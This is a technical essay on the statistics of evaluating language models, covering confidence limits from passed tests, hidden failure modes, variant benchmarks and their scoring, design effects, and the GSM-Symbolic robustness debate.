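If a model fails a share *p* of the problems in a task family, and a tester draws *n* problems independently and at random, the chance that the model passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 problems, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is lower for higher failure rates. A tester who sees 300 passes in 300 problems can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% describes the method. When the true rate is 1% or more, a tester who follows this rule will make that false statement less than 5% of the time.

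For other numbers of items, the limit is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. That is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and warns that such a trial does not prove the treatment harmless. Reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Likewise, a model's 300 passes mean little if the marking program accepts wrong answers. A single failure among the 300 items raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

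The same formula gives the chance that a test misses a weak spot, meaning a group of problems on which the model always fails.

| Share of problems in the weak spot | Chance that 100 random items all miss it | Items needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | About 3 million |

Even a test that includes problems from the weak spot may not reveal it. If a model fails 10% of ordinary problems and every problem in a weak spot that makes up 1% of the family, its overall failure rate is 10.9%. On a test of 1,000 items, chance alone typically moves the rate by about a point, so the tester couldn't reliably tell 10.9% from 10%. About ten of the failures would come from the weak spot, but to find it the tester would have to notice what those failures had in common.

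Passing the whole test also establishes much less about any one part of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients, such as an age group, using only the number of patients in that group. If 10 of the 300 items involve fractions, passing all ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on fractions. This figure comes from the exact formula because the approximation 3/*n* is too rough for so few items.

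These limits hold only if the test problems are independent. Variants made from one template tend to pass or fail together, so 300 of them may provide far less evidence than 300 separate problems. The limits also assume that the test and later use draw problems from the same distribution, so that any given problem is as likely to appear in one as in the other. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that their estimates of how often a model misbehaves varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. A failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the source of the problems.

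The test still gives a weaker guarantee when the two distributions differ by a known amount. If no problem is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most five times the rate in the test, so 300 passes support a limit of about 5%. Without such a cap there is no guarantee, because a kind of problem that never appears in the test could make up a fifth of the work, and the model could fail it every time.

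### One test for many kinds of use

A model usually has many users with different mixes of problems. Wu and colleagues analyse how many items a tester needs to certify it for all of them at once. Their task family is a set of tasks, each with a source of items and a rule for marking answers. On each task, a model gets good and bad marks with certain probabilities. A *capability* is any summary that depends only on those probabilities across the family, such as the full list of error rates or the highest error rate on the list. To certify a capability, a test must estimate it to within *ε* of its true value with probability at least 1 − *δ*. It must do so for every model the tester might face, including badly behaved ones.

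In the first setting Wu and colleagues study, each task is an *environment*, such as a clinic with its own mix of patients. If *m* environments have nothing in common, the number of items needed grows in proportion to *m*/*ε*². To prove this, they give each environment a single question, which the model gets wrong slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Determining whether the error rate is above or below half takes a number of answers proportional to 1/*ε*², and answers in one environment give no information about the others. For example, estimating one error rate to within five points at 95% confidence takes up to 385 items, so fifty separate environments would take about 19,000. Estimating only the highest error rate would not take fewer items, because any of the fifty environments could have it.

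Testing takes fewer items when environments overlap, because the same answer is evidence about several of them. Imagine two clinics that see only chest pain and rashes. Chest pain makes up 80% of cases at the first and 30% at the second. A tester draws 55% of the items from chest pain and 45% from rashes, and the model gets 10% of the chest pain cases and 30% of the rashes wrong. Its error rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%, at the first clinic, and 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30%, or 24%, at the second. The tester can assess the model for both clinics with one set of answers by giving each answer more or less weight depending on how common such cases are at each clinic.

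Large weights make an estimate less reliable. If a case is ten times as common at a clinic as in the test, each such item counts ten times, and so does any luck in the model's answer to it. The chi-squared divergence measures how far a clinic's mix *p* departs from the test's mix *q* in this respect:

χ²(*p*‖*q*) = Σ [*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)]² / *q*(*z*)

The sum runs over all items *z*, and the average squared weight is 1 + χ². The tester is free to choose *q*, and the best choice is the mix that keeps the largest divergence from any environment as small as possible. That smallest possible value is the *chi-squared radius* of the whole group:

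*V* = min over *q* of [ max over *i* of χ²(*pᵢ*‖*q*) ]

The best mix for the two clinics is the one above, with 55% chest pain. Each clinic's divergence from it is 0.25²/0.55 + 0.25²/0.45, so *V* is about 0.25.

Wu and colleagues prove that a number of items proportional to (1 + *V*) log(*m*/*δ*)/*ε*², where *V* is the radius, is enough to estimate every error rate. Fifty clinics where chest pain makes up between 30% and 80% of cases have a radius of at most 0.25, so the factor 1 + *V* is at most 1.25. Fifty clinics with no kind of case in common have a radius of 49, so the factor is 50 and the test needs about as many items as testing each clinic separately. The logarithm grows slowly with the number of environments, and some growth of this kind is unavoidable even when the radius is small. Wu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on *V* is unavoidable, under a condition that limits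 how much more common any item can be in an environment than in the test.

To use this method, a tester has to know how common each item is in every environment. Wu and colleagues assume that the tester knows this, but few testers do for real work. The chest pain patients must also be alike from clinic to clinic. If the first clinic sees mostly young athletes and the second mostly retired smokers, their chest pain cases are of different kinds, and the clinics' cases overlap less than they seem to.

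Genuine and altered riddles are two environments that share no items, so their radius is 1 and the factor is 2. A tester who includes altered riddles can therefore certify both kinds with about twice as many items as one kind needs. Making half of the items altered riddles would expose the weakness at once, and the tester could then weight those items at 1% to recover the 97.1% average. But it is hard to know which alterations to include. Changing the number of fish, reversing a condition or removing the trick would each create another environment, and the tester cannot tell from a model's answers to genuine riddles whether it would fail on one that the test left out.

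### A billion inputs and a hidden run of failures

The limits so far concern error rates. In their second setting, Wu and colleagues ask whether a tester can count a model's failures over all possible inputs, which is necessary to claim that it has none. Suppose the inputs are all 2ⁿ strings of *n* zeros and ones, and the tester tries *T* of them, choosing each based on earlier results, to estimate the number of failures to within *M*. Wu and colleagues prove that if *T*(2*M* + 1) is no more than 2ⁿ⁻², no strategy can succeed with a probability of at least 2/3 for every model, even if the models are limited to quite simple programs.

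In the proof, the tester must guess which of two models a coin toss has selected. One model never fails, and the other fails on a run of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs that starts at a random place. As long as the model keeps passing, a tester with a fixed strategy will try the same *T* inputs whichever model it is. The chance that any of them falls in the run is at most about *T*(2*M* + 1)/2ⁿ, which is no more than a quarter.

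At least three quarters of the time, the faulty model passes every test, and the tester must give the same estimate as for the perfect one. No estimate is within *M* of both 0 and 2*M* + 1. If the estimate is *M* or lower, it is wrong whenever the coin chose the faulty model and the tests missed the run, which happens with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the estimate is higher than *M*, it is wrong whenever the coin chose the perfect model, which happens with probability 1/2. Either way, the tester fails more than a third of the time. Choosing inputs at random does not help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones.

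With *n* = 30 there are 1,073,741,824 inputs. With *M* = 500, the faulty model fails on 1,001 of them, and a set of about 268,000 tests would probably miss them all. Such a model can be simple, since it only has to compare the input with the two ends of the run. Ordinary software can fail in the same way when a programmer mishandles a range of values. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for the kind of network behind language models, but they have not proved this.

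This model fails on about one problem in a million. Its 268,000 passes would support the true statement that it fails less than once in about 89,000 problems. The theorem therefore undermines a claim that the model never fails, but not a claim that it performs well on average. It gives no reason to worry that a model might pass hundreds of thousands of random tests and then fail often on problems from the same source.

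Whether one failure in a million matters depends on how the model is used. A service that handled ten million such problems a day would fail on about nine of them, which is trivial for riddles but not for drug doses. Someone who discovered the run could also make the model fail at will.

Testers can sometimes measure rare failures without running millions of random tests. Eshra and colleagues do this with a method that engineers use to estimate the risk of rare structural failures. A tester might run a few hundred prompts and keep the tenth that produce the worst behaviour. The least bad behaviour in that tenth becomes the cut-off. The tester then makes small random changes to the kept prompts, discards any new prompts that produce behaviour less bad than the cut-off, and again keeps the worst tenth. After four such stages, behaviour at least as bad as the final cut-off has a probability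 of about 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. The changes have to follow the original distribution of prompts, or this estimate would be wrong.

Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested ten models with public weights, and also measured answer length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They made the prompts by stringing together randomly chosen word fragments, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

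The method needs a graded measure of bad behaviour. Answer length works because an answer can be slightly or far too long, so the search can move step by step towards the worst cases. An answer to a riddle is usually just right or wrong, and a thousand correct answers do not show which riddle the model came closest to getting wrong. In Wu and colleagues' example, the result on an input next to the run of failures gives no sign that the next input will fail.

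### Lookup tables and limited memory

The guessing game works because nothing connects the tested inputs to the untested ones. The philosopher Ned Block raised a similar problem about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After each new remark, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine would respond sensibly to any remark, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the conversations did all the thinking.

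Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. His machine would handle every conversation within the hour, so certifying it for that would be correct, and it is not a counterexample to certification. The danger for a tester is a machine with a partial table that covers the tested items and little else.

Block considered the objection that his machine could not exist. He roughly estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, so there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was refuting a definition. But testers deal with machines that have actually been built. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes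 the related point that such a table is finite, so what matters is how fast the resources needed to pass the test grow as conversations get longer.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, combined this limit on memory with random sampling. If a machine responds sensibly in a large enough random sample of conversations, it can almost certainly do so in a large share of all possible ones. The sample would fit in a modest memory, but the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber assumed, generously, that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. Even that would be too little to hold a table for conversations of about 140 words, which people can speak in less than a minute.

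Shieber's later calculations, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also allow for the time a signal takes to cross the machine, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds.

The same reasoning applies to simple skills. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, too many for any computer to store the sum of each. If a model adds 300 random pairs correctly without a tool, we can be 95% confident that it would get at least 99% of all such sums right. It cannot have memorized that many sums, so it must have some method that works on pairs it was not trained on. The same score on three-digit sums would not show this, because a table could hold them all.

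*Representation in large language models* (2025) applies a similar test to the view that language models are lookup tables. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not contain 13 × 12, so success on unfamiliar inputs is evidence that a model does more than look up stored answers. The paper concludes that such results make the lookup view highly implausible in the cases it discusses, although they do not strictly prove what the models do instead.

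Limited memory rules out a table, but a general procedure can still fail in rare cases. When someone adds two numbers by hand, a carry passes through any column whose digits add up to 9. In a random pair of 20-digit numbers, the chance that a carry passes through ten such columns in a row is less than one in a billion. A model that lost track of carries this long would pass the test of 300 sums, and almost certainly a test of a million.

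### What could connect tested and untested problems

Certification becomes easy when a tester knows that any fault must be widespread. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with parity functions. A parity function is like a lamp with 30 switches, only some of which are connected to it. The lamp is on when an odd number of the connected switches are on. An electrician wants to check whether the wiring matches a plan showing which switches should be connected.

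If the wiring does not match the plan, at least one switch is connected in only one of them. Flipping that switch changes the lamp in one but not the other, so the two agree either before the flip or after it, but never both. The 2³⁰ settings therefore form pairs that differ only in that switch, with exactly one disagreement in each pair. Any wiring mistake makes the lamp wrong for half of all settings, and a test of 20 random settings would miss it only about once in a million times.

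The hidden run also had 2³⁰ inputs, and 268,000 tests were not enough there. The electrician's case differs because the electrician knows that the lamp follows some parity rule and that no other kind of fault can occur. Twenty tests would prove very little if a loose wire could make the lamp fail at one particular setting.

A language model that solves one problem may still fail on a similar one. Models failed on the altered riddles and chameleons, which differed from familiar problems by a word or a number. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to which untested problems a model will solve.

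Knowledge of how a system works is a better basis for assumptions about untested problems. The theorem about hidden failures applies only to testers who see nothing but inputs and answers. Anyone who could read the faulty program would find the two comparisons that cause the failures. It is far harder to work out a language model's method from its billions of numbers, but developers can give parts of the work to software that people understand. If a model passes every sum to a calculator, a tester can rely on the calculator for the arithmetic, including long carries, but still has to test everything else the model does, especially whether it sends the calculator the right sum.

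Past failures can also support an assumption about structure. If many models have failed mainly on problems that resemble famous ones but have different answers, a tester has reason to include more problems of that kind. Wu and colleagues suggest treating evaluation as a series of decisions, in which the tester chooses each query to probe the capability rather than relying on one fixed set. For instance, after a failure, the tester can try similar problems to find out how far the weakness extends.

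A tester can check such an assumption before relying on it by setting aside whole kinds of alteration. Suppose there are ten ways of altering a riddle, and the tester uses the results on eight of them to predict the model's accuracy on the other two. If such predictions keep succeeding, there is some reason to trust them for an eleventh, untried kind. The sample size is then ten, however many riddles each kind contains. As with the ten items on fractions, even if the predictions succeeded for all ten kinds, they could still fail for about a quarter of further kinds. That figure holds only if all the kinds, tried and untried, are like random draws from the same collection, but testers tend to think of the obvious alterations first.

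## How variant tests are built and scored

A tester who works from a list of ways to alter a problem is less likely to stop at the obvious ones. Most variants are of six kinds, which differ in what the tester changes and what a competent solver should then do. An old puzzle can illustrate all six: "A snail starts at the bottom of a 10-metre well. Each day it climbs 3 metres, and each night it slips back 2. On which day does it reach the top?" The answer is day 8, because the snail starts that day at 7 metres and reaches the top before it can slip again. Many people say day 10 because the snail gains one metre every 24 hours.

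| Kind of change | Variant | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A snail at the foot of a 10-metre well goes up 3 metres by day and down 2 by night. On which day does it get to the top? | Day 8 |
| New names or numbers | A beetle in a 12-metre pipe climbs 5 metres each day and slips back 3 each night | Day 5 |
| Irrelevant addition | The well is 2 metres wide, and a farmer dug it 40 years ago | Day 8 |
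| Small change that alters the answer | Each night the snail sleeps without slipping | Day 4 |
| Changed rule | All the numbers are in base 9 | Day 7 |
| Scrambled presentation | The sentences come in a different order, with spelling mistakes and stray spaces | Day 8 |

In base 9, "10" means nine, so the well is a metre shallower and the snail gets out a day sooner.

New numbers usually change the answer but not the method. A model that has memorized only the answer "day 8" fails the beetle version, but one that has memorized the steps of the solution can pass it. The sleeping snail version tests whether a model follows those steps even when they no longer apply.

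*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) adds variants that have no answer, for example because the depth of the well is missing. A competent solver should point this out. The four models tested, none of them recent, usually did so when information was missing, but they tended to calculate an answer anyway when the problem had an impossible premise.

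### From a problem to a template

A computer can produce many variants once someone has turned the problem into a template. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) does this with three short pieces of code: one writes the question, one works out the answer, and one draws the values at random. For a well of depth *D*, a daily climb of *c* and a nightly slip of *s*, the answer is

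day = ⌈(*D* − *c*) / (*c* − *s*)⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. The values can't be entirely random. If the slip is as large as the climb, a snail that doesn't get out on day 1 never will. *VAR-MATH* (2025), which makes templates from competition problems, therefore gives each variable its own set of allowed values, chosen to keep the problem about as hard as the original.

Tests that rename variables also need to check the new names. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) replaces the letters in 1,051 advanced mathematics problems with longer names. Some names are helpful, like "populationDensity", some join unrelated words that don't hint at the letter's role, like "walnutVioletTerrace", and some are random strings. A program rejects any new name that the problem already uses, and constants such as π keep their symbols.

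### Two opposite faults

Software testers have long changed a program's input and checked how the output changes. They often have no independent way to find the correct output, which *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) calls the oracle problem. *Metamorphic testing*, which *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (2023) credits to Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem by checking how two outputs relate. For example, a tester may not know the shortest route between two distant towns, but a route-finding program is faulty if opening a new road makes the route it returns longer.

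*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) brought the idea to language software with a set of methods called CheckList. Its invariance tests are same-answer variants. For instance, changing the place names in a review should not affect whether a program classifies the review as favourable. Its directional tests make a change that should move the answer in a known way.

In the same year, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to edit test items slightly, usually so that the correct answer changed. One example pairs "We ate spaghetti with forks", where the last phrase describes the eating, with "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", where it describes the spaghetti. A grammar-analysis program that scored 95.7% on a standard test analysed both the original and the edited sentence correctly in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. The program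 seemed to have a fixed preference for linking the phrase to one word or the other, whatever the phrase meant.

Same-answer and changed-answer variants detect different faults. A program that prints "day 8" whenever a question mentions a snail and a well would get every reworded, padded or scrambled version of the original right, and only a changed-answer variant would expose it. A program that works the puzzle out properly but misreads numbers when the text contains typos would solve the sleeping snail variant and fail the scrambled one. A test with only same-answer variants would rank the first program above the second, even though only the second works out the answer.

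### Scores

Suppose a test has *T* templates and *V* versions, where each version alters every template in the same way, for example by rewording it. Let *x*ₜᵥ be 1 if the model solves template *t* in version *v* and 0 otherwise. Let *A*ᵥ be the model's accuracy on version *v*, *A* its average accuracy over all versions, and *A*₀ its accuracy on the original problems.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
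| Variant gap | *A*₀ − *A* |
| Share of templates solved in every variant | (1/*T*) Σₜ minᵥ *x*ₜᵥ |
| Worst-variant accuracy | minᵥ *A*ᵥ |
| Spread across variants | maxᵥ *A*ᵥ − minᵥ *A*ᵥ |
| Rate of giving the old answer | Old answers given / variants for which the old answer is wrong |

Researchers use different names for these scores. *DynaMath* (2024) uses "worst-case accuracy" for the share of templates solved in every variant, and *UGMathBench* (2025) calls it "effective accuracy". Some papers report a drop as a percentage of the starting score, so a fall from 90% to 72% may appear as 18 percentage points or as 20%.

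Two models can tie on some of these scores and differ widely on others, as in these invented results for 100 templates:

| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Reworded | 82% | 94% |
| New numbers | 79% | 91% |
| Irrelevant addition | 81% | 50% |
| Scrambled presentation | 78% | 85% |
| Average of the four variants | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-variant accuracy | 78% | 50% |
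| Spread | 4 points | 44 points |

Both models have a variant gap of 10 points, but Model B would be a poor choice for reading customers' emails, which are full of irrelevant detail. The table doesn't show how many templates each model solved in all four variants. Each model made 80 mistakes in total, so that share could be as low as 20% if every mistake was on a different template. If the mistakes overlapped as much as possible, it would be 78% for Model A and 50% for Model B.

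The share of templates that a model solves in every variant also falls as a test adds variants, even if the wording makes no difference. A model that has a 95% chance of answering correctly each time, independently, solves all ten variants of a template only about 60% of the time. Comparing that with its 95% on the originals shows a large gap that is due entirely to chance. Asking each original question ten times would reveal this, because the model would also get all ten right about 60% of the time.

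A variant gap of zero doesn't prove stability either. If a change in wording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the model's accuracy stays the same. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports the percentage of items on which the model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Golsefid instead makes each kind of change at up to five levels of severity and reports the lowest level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's accuracy on the originals.

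How often a model gives the old answer helps to explain its failures on changed-answer variants. If it says "day 8" for the sleeping snail, it may be reciting, whereas "day 5" looks more like a counting mistake. The tester has to leave out variants whose answer happens to stay the same. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making "+" mean "×", but 2 + 2 is 4 under either rule. About a fifth of its items had such coincidences. Without the new rule or any examples of it, GPT-5 scored 19.8%, the same as ordinary arithmetic would score. It worked out enough from eight examples to score 73.7%, and with 512 it scored 87.7%.

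### Hard questions and awkward phrasing

A model may miss a question because the question is too hard for it in any form, or because of how someone phrased it. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two by putting each question to a model in many phrasings that should not affect the answer. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of phrasings in which the model gets question *i* right. The variance of all its marks, each 1 or 0, then splits into two parts:

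Var(*Y*) = Var(*p*ᵢ) + mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Var(*p*ᵢ) is large when the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. The mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) is large when the model gets the same question right sometimes and wrong other times. The *brittleness score* is that mean divided by the total variance.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions in five phrasings, and both get 80% of the answers right, giving a total variance of 0.16. The first model gets 80 questions right in every phrasing and 20 wrong in every phrasing, so its brittleness score is 0%. The second gets every question right in four of the five phrasings, so its score is 100%.

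Romanou and colleagues applied this to multiple-choice tests of knowledge, mathematics and logic, using typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, added personas and paraphrases. Phrasing accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the models with public weights, and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The largest average drop without worked examples in the prompt came from adding five quotation marks before and after the text, which lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 43.5% to 21.9%. With worked examples, the same change lowered the accuracy of another small model, Qwen3 8B, by about 27 points. Stray spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.6% to 72.2%, and typos lowered GPT-5 from 74.0% to 64.7%. Paraphrases lowered Claude's accuracy by less than half a point.

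A single kind of change altered the ranking of six public-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the effect because it includes cases where only two closely matched models swapped places. The rankings before and after still had a correlation of at least 0.63 on average.

The team acknowledges that the brittleness scores are upper limits, because each model answered each phrasing only once. A model that had a four-in-five chance of answering any question correctly, regardless of phrasing, would also score near 100%. Because the scores are proportions, a model that makes very few errors can still have a high score. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results don't represent its best performance.

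Some of the changes were also severe. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo. A language model checked 2,400 samples of the riskiest changes and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed for the answer. It agreed with human annotators 94% of the time. But a question that keeps all its information can still become much harder to read.

### Why 5,000 answers may be worth 164

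Variants of one template share a solution method, so a model that can't solve one will probably fail on the others. *ASyMOB* (2025), a test of symbolic algebra, found that nearly every model failed on the variants of some original problems, while certain models solved almost all the variants of others. A second variant of the same template therefore adds less information than a new problem.

Suppose each template has *m* variants, each answer has variance *σ*², and any two answers within a template have a correlation of *ρ*. The total score on a template then has a variance of *mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*². Independent answers would give only *mσ*². The ratio between them is the *design effect*:

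DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The *effective sample size* is the number of answers divided by the design effect. It estimates how many independent answers would be equally informative. With 100 templates, 50 variants each and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.6, or 30.4, so 5,000 answers are as informative as about 164 independent ones. If the model gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error is about 6.1 points, but a tester who treats the answers as independent will report about 1.1.

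More variants per template would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number the effective sample size could not exceed 100/0.6, or about 167. Using 200 templates with 25 variants each would raise it to about 325 with the same 5,000 answers. For the same reason, clinical examinations gain more from new cases than from new checklist items.

The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, but the effect can be large in real tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports its size for some of Anthropic's models. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, the true standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave as much information as about 700 independent ones, and the correlation between translations was about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage,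 the ratio was 3.05, so 9,622 questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

The smaller effective sample size also means that a run of passes establishes less. By the rule of three, 5,000 independent passes would support a failure rate below 0.06%, but 164 support only a limit of about 1.8%. The design effect describes variances, so using it in calculations like this gives only an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found in simulations of grouped data that accurate confidence intervals also require an adjustment to the degrees of freedom.

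Testers can measure the variant gap more precisely by subtracting the scores template by template instead of comparing two overall averages, because an original and its variants are usually hard or easy together. If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. Miller recommends the same method for comparing two models on the same questions.

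### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Changed-rule variants are the hardest of the six kinds to interpret, because the new rule may make the task harder. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven tasks of this kind for *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped, a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and addition in other bases. In base 9, for example, 45 + 26 is 72, because 5 + 6 makes eleven, which is one nine and two left over.

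GPT-4, the strongest model tested, got all the two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. When prompted to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether it understood the new rule, the team also asked it for the number that comes after a given one. It got 90% of these questions right in base 9, so misunderstanding the rule explains only a small part of the drop.

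Familiarity explains GPT-4's lower accuracy in base 9 better than difficulty does. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, but sums in base 8 have more digits still, and GPT-4 got 82.3% of those right. Base 8 is common in computing. After 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, which suggests that it could carry out most of the procedure but did not reliably do so without examples. Wu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

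### Controls for a sound test

A variant gap is evidence of brittleness only if the tester has ruled out other explanations. That takes five controls: equal difficulty, an unambiguous answer, control problems for the component skills, repeated trials, and human results on the same variants.

Changing a puzzle can accidentally change its difficulty. The beetle puzzle is a little harder than the snail puzzle because the beetle would overshoot the top, so the solver has to round up. A tester can avoid this by restricting the numbers. A tester can also check that the altered logic is not too hard by moving it to an unfamiliar setting, as Malek and colleagues did with their football fans.

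Rewording a question can change its correct answer without anyone noticing. For example, the answer to "On which day does the snail reach the top?" is 8, but the answer to "How many full days and nights pass before the snail's last climb?" is 7. To guard against this in their classification tasks, Otmakhova and colleagues had people answer each variant without seeing the original answer. People could also answer that they were unsure, and the team discarded variants that got this response.

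Control problems test the skills that a variant adds. A model that fails the base 9 snail puzzle should also get the question "What does 10 mean in base 9?" and a plain puzzle about a 9-metre well. If it passes both, it has the two skills but failed to combine them. If it doesn't know what "10" means in base 9, its failure on the variant is little evidence about whether it can solve snail puzzles.

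Repeated trials show how much a model's answers vary when nothing changes. Some testers try to avoid repeating trials by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against this because it can change the model's behaviour and make the results less precise. For example, a model might get one question right 51% of the time and another 49% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it might always get one right and the other wrong, so its score would depend more on which questions the test happened to include.

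Finally, people should take the same variants under similar conditions. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 pairs from each of four benchmarks, and nobody answered items they had written. On film reviews, their accuracy fell by 0.4 points after the edits, while the model's fell by 9.6. On Quoref, a test of working out whom a passage refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1. Part of the model's drop on Quoref may therefore have come from harder or less clear questions rather than from brittleness.

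## The GSM-Symbolic experiment and its re-examinations

The best-known variant experiment on language models lacked several of these controls. In October 2024, six researchers from Apple and Washington State University turned school mathematics problems into templates to generate variants. They took the results as evidence that language models do not really reason. Other researchers have since questioned the statistics, the wording of the variants and the size of the numbers in them.

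### Templates, extra clauses and irrelevant statements

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. In one problem, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and the task is to find the number of balls, which is 14. In one variant, the child has 238 toys, including 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, so the answer is 90. The team produced 50 variants of each problem and gave all 5,000 to 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt. People read ten variants from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved.

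Of the 25 models, 22 had lower average scores on the variants than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names, which made little difference. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of 100 variants. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics.

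Other versions had extra clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An extra clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second extra clause takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces the total to $18.

The last version, GSM-NoOp, added a statement that seemed relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five and answered 185.

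| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also replaced the worked examples with eight solved variants of the same problem, without the irrelevant statement. Most models still did badly, though a few weaker ones improved a lot. The team hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

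The versions with extra clauses are weak evidence of brittleness, because they are harder, and a model can fail a harder problem without being brittle. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, but acknowledged that one clause may add more than one step. The discount clause, for instance, requires a comparison and a percentage. And o1-preview did slightly better with two extra clauses than with none.

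### How much chance explains

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that much of the variation between sets was unsurprising. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of about four points. The best and worst of 50 such sets will typically be about 18 points apart, which is more than the gap observed for Gemma 2 9B. The real sets probably varied less because they shared templates, some of which a model nearly always solves. Chance variation is also largest when accuracy is near 50%, so scores on the harder versions would vary more even if nothing else changed.

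The three then tested whether each model's average drop was larger than chance would explain. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. Comparisons across groups of seven models gave weak evidence of a general decline. However, every model did significantly worse when the problems included irrelevant statements.

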